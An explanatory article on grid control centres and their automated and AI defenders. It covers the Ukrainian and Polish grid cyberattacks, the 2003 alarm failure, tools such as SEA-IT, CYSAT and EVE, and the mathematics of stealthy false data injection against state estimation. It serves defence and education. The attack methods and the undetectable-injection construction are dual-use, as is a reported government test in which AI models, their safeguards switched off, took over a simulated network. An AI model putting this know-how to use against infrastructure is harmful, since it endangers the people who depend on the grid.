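# Automated and AI Defenders in Electrical Grid Control Centres

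## How a grid control centre works and how grids have been attacked

An electrical grid control centre is the staffed site from which engineers monitor and operate all or part of a power grid in real time. The lines, transformers and switches they control may be hundreds of kilometres away, so they rely on software to see the grid and act on it. Attackers have used that dependence to cut off customers' power, most clearly in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Automated defenders are programs that help people notice such an attack, work out what is happening, or stop it. Some apply fixed rules or equations that describe how the grid behaves, and others use machine learning. The newest candidates are language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions and write code, and AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools.

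### Keeping supply and demand equal

The wires of a grid store almost no energy. Whatever customers draw at a given moment, power stations, batteries and other sources must deliver at that same moment. The measure of the balance is frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, which follows the speed at which the large generators turn together. When demand exceeds supply, the shortfall comes out of the energy of those spinning machines, and they slow down. In the first moments the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

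f₀ × ΔP / (2H) hertz per second,

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power as a share of the generating capacity that is running, and H is the number of seconds for which the machines could supply their full output from their rotation alone. Take a 50-hertz grid with H at 5 seconds that suddenly loses 2 per cent of its generation. The frequency drops by 0.1 hertz each second. If nothing responded, it would reach 49 hertz after ten seconds, the level at which automatic devices in continental Europe begin to disconnect customers to save the rest of the system.

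Automatic controls at the power stations correct most disturbances within seconds, before anybody in the control room could act. Operators work over minutes and hours. They tell power stations to raise or lower their output, keep voltages within limits and take lines out of service for maintenance. They also try to keep the grid able to lose any single line or generator without overloading the rest. A transmission system operator does this for the high-voltage network that spans a country or region, and a distribution system operator does it for the lower-voltage networks that reach homes and businesses.

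Much of this work is switching at substations, the sites where transformers change the voltage and circuit breakers connect or disconnect lines. A breaker is a switch that can interrupt a line's full current. It opens when an operator commands it to, or when a protection relay, a device at the substation, measures a current or voltage beyond its limit. Anyone who gains control of the breakers can therefore black out a district without damaging anything.

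### One measurement and one command

Suppose a line is carrying 480 amps. At the substation, a current transformer reduces this to a proportional 0.8 amps, which instruments can measure. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small industrial computer, converts the signal to a number and sends it to the control centre by fibre, radio or a mobile network. There the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects it, typically every few seconds, along with readings from every other substation. SCADA raises an alarm if the reading exceeds the line's limit, and updates the figure beside the line on the operator's diagram.

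The same reading also goes to the energy management system (EMS), the software that turns SCADA data into a model of the whole grid. The EMS first estimates the most likely condition of the grid from many imperfect measurements, a step called state estimation. It then removes each line or generator from the model in turn and calculates where the power would flow instead. So the operator may see the 480 amps as a reading within seconds, and some minutes later as a warning that this line would overload if its neighbour failed.

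To send a command the other way, the operator selects a breaker on the diagram, chooses "open" and confirms. SCADA then sends a message to the RTU. Many systems send two, one to select the breaker and one to operate it, so that a single garbled message cannot switch the wrong device. The RTU energises a coil, the breaker opens in less than a tenth of a second, and a contact on the breaker's mechanism signals the new position, which updates the symbol on the operator's screen.

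The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, describes this chain at the substations that connect wind and solar farms to the grid. Nobody works at these sites day to day. Each has an RTU, protection relays, a local screen for visiting engineers, converters that connect older serial equipment to modern networks, and a main and a backup link to the distribution operator's SCADA.

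Many of the protocols on these links date from a time when only the utility's own equipment could access the line. An RTU typically checks that a command has the right form and comes from an expected address, but it cannot check who is issuing it, so an intruder using an operator's workstation can send the same commands as the operator. This can lead to a loss of control, in which the operator's commands no longer reach the equipment, or a loss of view, in which readings no longer reach the operator, who then cannot tell whether a substation is working.

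### Two kinds of computer and two kinds of watchkeeper

Everything in that chain is operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Email, billing and personnel records run on information technology (IT). The two are usually connected because planners want grid data at their desks and suppliers want to maintain equipment remotely, and intruders look for these connections.

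Control-room operators are trained in electricity and monitor power flows, voltages and breaker positions. The security operations centre, usually a separate team, monitors logins, network traffic and running programs. Operators can see a breaker open without an order, but signs of the stolen password used to open it may have appeared months earlier in records that only the security team reads. Bader, Wagner and Serror built a simulator to train control-room staff, IT and OT personnel and managers for cyber incidents on power grids. Their first pilot sessions, which they call preliminary, suggested that practising together improved cooperation between these groups.

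Security teams in offices have two standard remedies, and both are harder to use in OT. One is the patch, a supplier's correction for a flaw, which an office can often install overnight. Grid controllers stay in service for decades, sometimes longer than their makers support them. Restarting one takes a substation off the operator's screen, and a patch that upsets its timing could cause the outage it was meant to prevent. So utilities test patches first, then wait for a maintenance window or send someone to a remote site. The Polish farms show how leaving devices unpatched can weaken other protections. Some of their RTUs had a function that checks the digital signature of new firmware, the device's built-in software, but CERT Polska found it switched off on every one. Turning it on might not have helped, because a known flaw allowed attackers to bypass the check, and the manufacturer had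 fixed that flaw only in a version newer than those CERT Polska lists at the farms.

The other remedy is to disconnect a suspect computer and investigate afterwards. One employee loses a morning's work if the computer is an office laptop, but disconnecting a SCADA server causes a loss of view and control, which may be what the attacker wanted.

### Western Ukraine, December 2015

The first publicly known blackout caused by a cyberattack began in Ukraine on the afternoon of 23 December 2015. Booz Allen's *When the Lights Went Out* (2016) names the three distribution companies that lost power as Prykarpattyaoblenergo, Kyivoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo. The main official account in English is *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is based on interviews by a team of American officials with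 staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The team could not examine the technical evidence, but the interviews and documents were consistent with one another.

The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for some time. All three companies had found BlackEnergy, a program that gives an outsider remote access, which had reportedly arrived in emails with infected Office documents. CISA reached no conclusion on whether it played a part in the outage. The companies believed that the attackers had already collected genuine user names and passwords. The attackers could use these to log in through the companies' own remote-access connections, which made their activity hard to tell from an employee's.

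On the day, the attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of one another. Several attackers working remotely opened breakers with the companies' own control software or with ordinary remote-administration tools. According to press accounts, an operator at Prykarpattyaoblenergo watched the cursor move across his screen and open one breaker after another while his mouse had no effect. He was then logged out and could not get back in. About 225,000 customers lost power, which some later accounts round up to 230,000.

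The attackers then tried to hinder recovery. They ran KillDisk, a program that erases files and leaves a computer unable to start. They also corrupted the firmware of the converters that linked substation equipment to the network, so the control centres could no longer command those substations, even from a clean computer. CISA also reports that they scheduled shutdowns of the backup power supplies for the companies' servers. A flood of calls tied up the call centres so that customers could not report outages, according to a SANS Institute analysis cited in Security Affairs' *A DHS report confirms the use of BlackEnergy in the Ukrainian outage*.

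Crews limited the damage by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which restored supply after one to six hours. The computers took far longer to recover, and all three companies were still working under constraints when the American alert came out two months later. A grid would have fared worse if its breakers could not be operated on site, or if its owner no longer employed enough people to visit them.

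### Kyiv, December 2016

A year later attackers cut power again, this time with much less manual work. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, breakers opened at Pivnichna, a transmission substation north of Kyiv belonging to the national operator, Ukrenergo. The city lost about a fifth of the power it was using at that hour. Ukrenergo's staff switched the substation to manual control and restored supply in a little over an hour.

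The security companies ESET and Dragos published their analyses of the malware in June 2017, ESET under the name Industroyer and Dragos under the name CrashOverride. The American government's alert, CISA's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017), drew on their reports and described the link to the outage cautiously, as a reported use against Ukrainian infrastructure. In 2015 the attackers had clicked on breakers one at a time. Industroyer contained modules that produced valid commands in several of the standard protocols used between control centres and substations, so it could open breakers on a timer without anyone controlling it. Another module wiped computers afterwards. This automation removes most of the time a defender would have between the first odd event on the screen and the outage. Because the commands are valid, each one may look on its own like an ordinary order from the control centre.

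Another module targeted protection relays but apparently failed because of a programming mistake. Dragos later reanalysed the attack and argued that this module was central to the plan, because the attackers expected operators to hurry to close the breakers by hand, as they had the year before, and re-energise equipment that the relays no longer protected. If so, the attackers intended lasting physical damage but caused only a short blackout. Dragos inferred this intention from the code and nobody has confirmed it, but the possibility is a reason to check the relays before restoring power quickly.

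Western governments largely agree that Russia was behind the two Ukrainian attacks. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the first. In 2020 the United States indicted officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the attacks. In 2021 CISA added a statement to its alerts on both attacks that the US government attributes them to Russian state actors. Russia denies involvement.

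### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and frost, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. CERT Polska judged that a single actor was responsible and intended only to cause destruction, with no ransom demand.

The attackers entered the farms' networks through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. They then damaged whatever they could reach in the substations: RTUs, converters, local screens and, in two cases, protection relays. Part of this was automated, since devices failed in the order of their network addresses. The distribution operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The turbines and panels kept generating because the RTU carries readings and commands, and a farm can run without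 it. According to CERT Polska, the attackers' access also put generation at risk, but even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

The large heat and power plant came closer to serious harm, which an automated defender helped prevent. An intruder had been in its network between March and July 2025 and had shown interest in computers with "scada" in their names. Security software on the plant's machines had flagged a probable theft of passwords during those months. On 29 December, attackers tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, across the network. CERT Polska could not establish whether they were the same people. Antivirus software did not recognise the file, but endpoint detection and response software, which monitors what programs do as they run, had placed decoy files on the machines. When the wiper began to alter these files, the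 software blocked it, halting the destruction on more than 100 computers where it had already started. A modified version failed the same day. The attackers then overwrote parts of some server disks by a route that avoided the installed operating system.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* showed that the attacks had interrupted production, contrary to the public account of the previous half year. At about seven that morning, a smaller plant, which heats the homes of some 50,000 people, lost its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water. The attackers had stopped several programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run industrial machinery, and locked them with a password. Operators reset the controllers to factory settings and restored their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost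 heat or electricity.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, so its staff assumed one of them had caused the stoppage by mistake and reported it for information only. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it already knew of other attacks that day. Recovery started around 7:30, but the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10. The factory resets that brought the turbine back also erased the controllers' logs, which investigators later needed.

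Investigators took more than three months to find how the attackers had got into the heat and power plant. The attackers had come from one of the wind farms, over a private mobile data network that the distribution operator used to reach remote equipment. The operator required its own SCADA traffic to pass through a simple serial link, which makes it harder to move from a farm into the operator's systems, but it had set no rule for the mobile router's management page. The network also let any connected device contact any other, and one device belonging to the plant still had its default password. CERT Polska surveyed other companies and found that networks this open are common in Poland.

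Who carried out the attack remains disputed. CERT Polska points to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, because the servers and routers used in the attack largely match that group's. It found that the wiper somewhat resembles the tools of Sandworm, the group usually blamed for the Ukrainian blackouts, but not enough to support an attribution. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report*, a security vendor's summary, links Static Tundra to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and notes that Dragos and ESET see possible involvement by Sandworm, which belongs to the GRU. Both explanations implicate Russia, but they differ on which service was responsible and on whether a group previously known for spying has taken up sabotage.

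### What AI gives attackers

The manufacturing company attacked on the same day as the Polish farms was hit by a different wiper. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote part of it. The wiper's method for saving time made it slower than simply overwriting each file. The concern was more serious by 19 August 2026, when the US National Security Agency and four other agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against industrial controllers in the United States. Energy was among the most targeted sectors. The agencies describe reconnaissance and preparation, and report no outage. They expect AI to sharply reduce the skill and time such attacks require. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)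 reported that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the number of completed runs at 11 for the first model and 12 for the second. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and an older model failed every time. The better of the two models needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Despite its name, Zero Energy imitates a commercial research firm and has no grid equipment. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than it intended. The network ran automated protection on its computers but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm, so Britain's National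 Cyber Security Centre does not regard the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

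## Situational awareness in the control room

An alarm helps only if somebody notices it, understands it and foresees what will happen if nobody acts. Researchers who study pilots, surgeons and other people in charge of fast-changing systems call this situational awareness. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perception of what is going on, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will happen next. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the American and Canadian grids, applies the same levels to grid operators in its 2017 guideline *Situational Awareness for the System Operator*.

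*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (2024), by Anderson, Kincic and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, works through an example on an invented grid. Three parallel lines connect Seattle and Renton. The operator's display shows one in white, meaning it is out of service, and green bars show that the other two are each at about 70 per cent of the power they can carry without overheating. Reading those symbols is perception. Comprehension is realising that nothing is overloaded, but that two lines are carrying the load of three. Projection is working out what would happen if one of the two failed. The remaining line would have to carry about 140 per cent of its limit, its protection would disconnect it, and the power would shift to other lines that might then overload too.

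Moving from perception to projection adds no new data to the screen, so operators can have plenty of measurements and still lack situational awareness. Even a small or mid-sized transmission company collects thousands of readings every few seconds, far more than anyone can read. Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024) complain in *Digital Twin + AI* that operators have too many displays and too much manual work between seeing a number and deciding what to do about it.

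### Alarms and wide-area displays

Alarms aid perception by picking out the few readings that need attention. A status alarm signals that a device has changed state, such as a breaker opening. A limit alarm signals that a measurement, such as the voltage on a line, has gone above or below a set value. The energy management system adds each alarm to a list and marks it with a sound or a colour.

The alarm list works well on a quiet day, but in bad weather it can grow faster than anyone can read it. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* gives 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, as an example of a flood. Many of these alarms share a cause. If lightning strikes a line, the breakers at both ends open, the relays report that they have operated, nearby voltages sag and the flow on other lines rises. Grouping software uses a map of the grid's connections to present these alarms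 as one event, the loss of a named line. Triage software ranks alarms by urgency and holds back the trivial ones, but a rule that hides a harmless alarm during a storm may also hide the same alarm when it matters.

A list also gives little sense of where things are happening, so many control rooms have a wall-sized map of the main lines and power stations that changes as equipment goes in and out of service. Over the past two decades, American utilities have added phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current many times a second and timestamp each reading precisely so that software can compare distant points at the same instant. According to PNNL's *The Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center Marks 20 Years of Advancing Grid Innovation* (2026), these units made it possible to detect from the control room oscillations in which power swings back and forth between regions.

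### What would follow if one more thing failed

Real-time contingency analysis projects how the whole grid would respond to a contingency, which is the loss of a line, transformer, generator or breaker. The energy management system does this by removing one item at a time from its model. Anderson and colleagues describe contingency lists that cover equipment above 99 kilovolts, generators of at least 50 megawatts, and pairs that could plausibly fail together, such as two lines on the same towers. For a large region like the western United States, each run can include more than 9,000 cases.

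The full calculation solves the equations of the network afresh each time. A faster approximation uses a number worked out in advance for each pair of lines:

flow after the loss = flow before + d × flow on the lost line,

where d is the share of the lost line's power that moves to the line in question. The operator's mental sum for Seattle and Renton assumed that d was 1, because it moved all the power to the surviving line. The software put the result at 134.8 per cent of the limit, not 140. That corresponds to a d of about 0.93, with the remaining 7 per cent or so finding other routes. The rough estimate was good enough to show the danger. In an unusual situation even an experienced operator may know which way a change will push the grid but not how far.

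The program described by Anderson and colleagues labels a contingency "potentially harmful" if it would load equipment to 95 per cent of its rating and "harmful" above 100 per cent. Sometimes the program finds no solution, which may mean an error in the model or a real risk of voltage collapse, and the operator usually phones an engineer to find out which. The method compares one steady state with another and assumes the grid would survive the transition. It checks only preset limits and generally does not follow a cascade, in which each overloaded line that disconnects overloads the next.

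As of 2024, NERC's standards required each transmission operator and each of the 18 reliability coordinators, which oversee whole regions of North America, to perform a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes. The assessment must determine whether the grid is exceeding its limits or would do so after a contingency. Most utilities run one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if the software fails. Operators must correct a breach of the most serious limits, those that guard against a spreading blackout, within about 15 minutes. They begin with steps that cost nothing, such as switching equipment that raises or lowers voltage, then pay power stations to change their output, and as a last resort cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest.

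### How operators choose

Operators rarely list their options and compare them. The psychologist Gary Klein found the same among firefighters and called what they did recognition-primed decision making. An experienced person recognises a familiar kind of situation, thinks of one response that has worked before, and imagines carrying it out. They choose that response if it seems likely to work, and otherwise consider the next option in the same way.

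In the version that Anderson and colleagues apply to the grid, cues from alarms and displays bring to mind an explanation of what is happening, which the operator then tests. For example, a line showing zero flow should have an open breaker, and the power entering a substation should match the power leaving it. Contingency analysis supplements this mental simulation, and written procedures and checklists provide much of the response. Most American operators come from line crews, substations or naval reactors, and they tend to distrust new tools until the tools have proved consistent. The method is quick and suits experienced operators, but it depends on the cues being current and on the correct explanation being one the operator already knows.

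### The alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. No attacker caused it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the two governments' 2004 joint report, traced its start to overgrown trees and to the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. FirstEnergy's neighbours American Electric Power (AEP) and PJM, which coordinated the grid to the east, tried to warn it.

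| Time | On the grid or in the computers | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Alarms stop arriving, and nobody remarks on it |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | AEP phones at 14:32; the operator has no sign of any such event |
| 14:41–14:54 | The server running the alarm program fails, then its backup | IT staff receive automatic pages but do not tell the operators |
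| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and stays out, at 44 per cent of its rating | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and think they have repaired it | The alarm program is still frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree, at 88 per cent of its rating | No alarm, but worried calls from power stations follow |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton goes out for good | A minute later an operator tells IT staff that nothing seems to be updating |
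| 15:56 | The Sammis–Star line appears to be overloaded | PJM phones; the operators cannot confirm it and suspect AEP's system |
| 16:06 | Sammis–Star disconnects | The cascade begins |

The alarm program had got stuck on one event while new data piled up behind it. When the first server failed, the backup took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. The rest of the energy management system largely kept collecting correct measurements, and it sent them to neighbouring control rooms as usual. An operator could have found the open breakers by searching the displays one by one, but the room had no map board that would have made a missing line stand out.

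Investigators modelled the grid as it stood just before 15:05 and found that none of more than 800 possible failures would have broken a limit. Once the Harding–Chamberlin line was out, the grid could no longer safely withstand certain further losses, and the rules of the time required FirstEnergy to correct this within 30 minutes. FirstEnergy did not know that it needed to act, and it did not routinely run contingency analysis. The Task Force calculated that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. By 15:46, FirstEnergy would have had to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of load, and even that might have been too late.

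### Missing information and stale information

FirstEnergy's operators had no reason to search for a problem, because their screens looked normal and an empty alarm list on an ordinary afternoon means that the grid is healthy. If the screens had gone blank, the operators would have known that something was wrong and could have phoned a neighbouring operator or sent a crew. The paper charts on the wall kept scrolling, but their pens were driven by the failed servers and drew the last valid reading as a straight line, which the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

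FirstEnergy's outdated picture of the grid then led its operator to reject new evidence. When AEP phoned again at 15:19 to say that its equipment had confirmed the first Star–South Canton event, the operator replied that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem. This mistaken confidence contributed to AEP's decision a minute later to treat its own correct readings as a fluke.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, had both visible and hidden problems with its monitoring tools that afternoon. Its state estimator could not reach a solution because the model still included a line that had gone out of service. Staff saw this and worked on it, but lost more than an hour because an analyst forgot to switch the program's automatic runs back on before going to lunch. A second tool, which monitored key points on the grid, kept producing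 results with no sign of an error. NERC's own investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, found that this tool took its list of outages from a data exchange that nobody was required to update in real time. With current data, it would have shown the danger by 15:10. MISO also received notice that breakers had opened on the Harding–Chamberlin line, but its software did not link them to the loss of a line, and staff discovered the outage only that evening.

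More sensors or a spare data link can make up for missing readings. Stale readings call for a check on the monitoring itself, such as a visible age on each reading or a test alarm that has to arrive every few minutes. FirstEnergy's system had no way to detect that its alarms had stopped. NERC also faulted the company's IT staff for not testing the alarm program after the restart. The absence of routine alarms was another clue, since NERC pointed out that scores of them would have arrived on an ordinary day in the hour and a half before anyone grew suspicious. A phone call is another check, if the listener is willing to doubt the screen. PNNL researchers who studied transcripts from the blackout concluded that control rooms would need to call one another even with complete data, because operators also have to know what their neighbours are doing.

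### Joining network events to grid events

By 15:00, FirstEnergy's IT staff knew that servers were failing, and its operators knew that people kept phoning about lines that seemed to be in service. Together they had most of the explanation, but they had no formal procedure for sharing what they knew. The operators first told IT about the alarm problem at 15:42.

A cyberattack divides the evidence between operators and security staff in much the same way. For example, a breaker might open at 02:25 although no relay has detected a fault. Operators may assume that the breaker is defective. The security team may have a record of an engineer's account logging in at 02:10 from an unfamiliar address, but assume that the engineer is on call. On a single timeline, the two events suggest an intruder who could be about to open more breakers. The teams also need each other to respond. Security staff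 can identify the computer that sent the command, but only an operator can judge whether the grid can do without that computer for an hour.

Utilities have practical reasons for keeping the teams apart. Operators are certified in grid operation and work shifts, while security staff often cover the whole company and work mainly with office systems. The teams also use different tools. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), another US government laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), found that most security products suit office IT and do not transfer directly to operational networks. It has built several tools to bridge the gap. In a separate report, NREL noted that utilities might not treat cyberattacks as part of operators' required training. Without that training, an operator who has handled many storms but no intrusions will tend to mistake an intrusion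 for a storm, a broken device or a careless contractor, as the staff of the smaller Polish heating plant did in December 2025.

A useful joint display of security alerts and operational alarms has to match events by time and equipment, and leave out most of the rest. Copying every security alert into the operators' alarm list would only add to an already excessive number of alarms. Getting software to distinguish an intrusion from a fault is a separate and difficult problem.

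### SEA-IT, CYSAT and EVE

Control rooms routinely use alarm lists, contingency analysis and oscillation detection, but they have used machine learning much less. Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s, such as ways to choose which failures to study first, yet Anderson and colleagues found that utilities had put few if any of them into their control rooms. The layout of a grid changes constantly as lines go in and out of service, which makes it hard to assemble training data that stay valid.

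The SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT), from NLR, uses a language model to triage alarms. Kroposki shows how it might handle a sudden disturbance. An operator asks it to check the alarms and run simulations. It reports that lines at many substations are down and no measurements are arriving, and offers to restart the communication link. It then reports overloaded lines and offers to recalculate the power flows. When it reports a falling frequency, it offers to adjust the power stations. The operator answers yes or no to each offer. Finally, it warns that demand will probably rise within two hours and that a formal energy emergency is possible, and it identifies the NERC procedure that applies. In terms of Endsley's levels, the tool condenses many alarms into a few statements, gives a reason for them and predicts what may happen next.

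The example assumes an ordinary fault, but an attacker could also cut off measurements from many substations at once, as happened at the Polish wind and solar farms. In that case, restarting the link would not be the obvious first step. The exchange uses no data on logins or network traffic. SEA-IT is part of a wider assistant project, eGridGPT, and runs on the utility's own computers because NERC's security rules, as Kroposki reads them, currently rule out cloud services. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), presented in June 2026, shows SEA-IT as a dashboard and lists obstacles to adoption. These include confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of training sets and the possibility of extreme events unlike any in the model's training data. Neither presentation reports that operators have used SEA-IT on a live grid, or how often its summaries are right.

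The Cybersecurity Situational Awareness Tool (CYSAT) comes closer to showing grid and security data together. It follows an earlier NREL tool, IViz-OT, which combined security logs with grid data on one dashboard. NREL's *Cybersecurity Situational Awareness Tool for Hydropower* describes a single display of grid operations, network traffic and intrusions, with fixed rules to detect known attacks and machine learning to detect stealthier ones. NREL designed CYSAT for hydropower plants paired with batteries, which help keep the grid's frequency steady. An attacker might disconnect lines there or alter the signals that set the plant's output. The laboratory has tested CYSAT against simulated attacks on its cyber range, a replica of grid equipment and networks built for such tests, and has taken advice from PJM and the utility group Berkshire Hathaway Energy.

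Meehan (2024), in *At the Intersection of Hydropower and Cybersecurity*, reported that CYSAT was in the final stages of development and that the team was looking for a field demonstration. In January 2026 NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* still used the future tense, saying that the tool "will be easily integrated into standard system operations". The tests on the range are evidence that it can detect the attacks its designers chose to stage. Only trials with operators could show whether someone managing a storm would notice its warning, believe it and call the security team.

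PNNL's programme, Enhanced Visibility and Event Response (EVE), is the newest and broadest of the three. PNNL (2026) announced it on 7 May as a test bed where utilities can try AI tools "without real-world consequences". It starts in the laboratory's Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, which has two simulated control rooms and has trained working operators for years. Researchers can therefore watch experienced people use a new tool under realistic pressure. PNNL wants EVE to deal with cyber intrusions, physical attacks and manipulated communications together. It also plans controls that would reconfigure the grid on their own or split off a section to run as an island.

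## False measurements and the limits of checking them

In a false data injection attack, some of the measurements that reach the control centre's software are false, though the software works normally. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's measurements were largely correct but its alarm program had failed. An intruder could alter measurements in a substation's RTU, on the link to the control centre, or in the database where SCADA stores them. Operators might then try to relieve an overload that does not exist, or overlook a real one. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) also describes combined attacks, in which an intruder opens a breaker and alters measurements to hide the loss of the line.

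Control centres have checked their measurements for decades, because meters drift and break even without an attack. The check is part of state estimation and good at finding an isolated error. But it works by comparing measurements with one another, so it cannot detect false readings that all agree.

### How state estimation works

The state of a grid is the smallest set of numbers from which software can calculate every power flow. It consists of the voltage and phase angle at each bus, which is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The phase angle is how far the voltage wave at a bus runs ahead of or behind the wave at a chosen reference bus. Power flows from buses that are ahead towards buses that are behind.

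Engineers often use a simplified version called the DC power flow model, which despite its name describes alternating-current grids. It leaves out differences in voltage and treats the flow on each line as the difference in angle between its ends, divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current. In this model

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of m measurements, and x is the list of n state variables, in this case the angles. H is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, which the software calculates from the grid's layout and reactances. Multiplying H by x gives the readings that perfect meters would produce, and e is the list of the real meters' errors.

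There are normally more measurements than unknowns, and every meter is slightly wrong, so no set of angles fits all the readings exactly. The estimator chooses the x that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − (Hx)ᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

where the sum runs over all the measurements and σᵢ is the standard deviation, or typical size, of meter i's error. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight. The solution is the weighted least-squares estimate,

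x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W is a table with the weights 1/σᵢ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and ⁻¹ means the inverse.

The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between each reading and the value that the estimated state implies. The bad-data test sums the weighted squares of the residuals to get J(x̂) and raises an alarm if this total exceeds a threshold τ. If the meters' errors follow a normal distribution, J(x̂) follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers can therefore set τ so that genuine measurements trigger an alarm only with a small probability α, such as 5 per cent. After an alarm, the software typically removes the reading whose residual is largest relative to its normal spread and estimates the state again.

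### A three-bus example

Take three buses joined in a triangle, with a reactance of 1 on every line and equally accurate meters measuring the flows P12, P13 and P23. The true flows are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, in units of 100 megawatts. With the angle at bus 1 as the reference, the model gives

P12 = −θ₂, P13 = −θ₃, P23 = θ₂ − θ₃,

so θ₂ is −0.1 and θ₃ is −0.2 radians. Two readings would be enough to find the two angles, and the third provides a check. The angle falls by the same total from bus 1 to bus 3 whichever way one goes round, so P12 + P23 must equal P13.

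| Readings received | P12 | P13 | P23 | Estimated flows | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| P12 alone changed | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 |
| Consistent false set | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Changing P12 alone to 0.4 makes the two routes disagree by 0.3. The estimator weights the three meters equally, so it spreads the disagreement over them and leaves a residual of size 0.1 on every line. If each meter has a typical error of 0.02 and α is 5 per cent, the result is far above the test's threshold. A change of less than about 0.07 to a single reading would pass more often than not. Because the residuals are equal in size, the test can show that a reading is wrong but not which one. To find the false reading, the control centre would need at least one more meter.

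The consistent false set passes the software's check with no residual because all three readings agree exactly. The operator would see line 1–2 carrying twice its true flow and line 2–3 carrying nothing.

### The result of 2009

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen on any grid that uses this model. Let a be the list of changes to the measurements, so that the control centre receives z + a. Suppose that a = Hc, where c is any list of n numbers. The estimator then returns x̂ + c instead of x̂, and the new residual is

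(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂.

This equals the old residual, so the false measurements pass whenever the true ones would have passed. The list c is the error in the estimated state, and the algebra does not limit its size. In the three-bus example, c changes θ₂ by −0.1 and leaves θ₃ unchanged, so Hc adds 0.1 to P12, nothing to P13 and −0.1 to P23. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would reject the true and false measurements equally often. Engineers already had methods for handling several related errors at once, but Liu and colleagues pointed out that those methods relied on the same residual test to detect errors.

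A consistent change can involve only a small part of the grid, because each bus connects to only a few others and its angle affects only a few meters. Tests of this used the IEEE systems, standard example grids that most studies in this field use and identify by their number of buses. In the 300-bus system, which has 1,122 meters, an attacker could falsify most state variables one at a time, without disturbing the others, by altering at most 10 meters. The hardest variable required fewer than 40.

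### How realistic the attack is

The proof assumes that the attacker knows H and can alter the right readings before the estimator uses them. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) called these strong requirements in a longer paper with the same title. H changes whenever a line fails or goes out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. However, the longer paper also showed that an attacker's changes do not have to be perfectly consistent, because the threshold that allows for ordinary meter errors also allows for some inconsistency in an attack.

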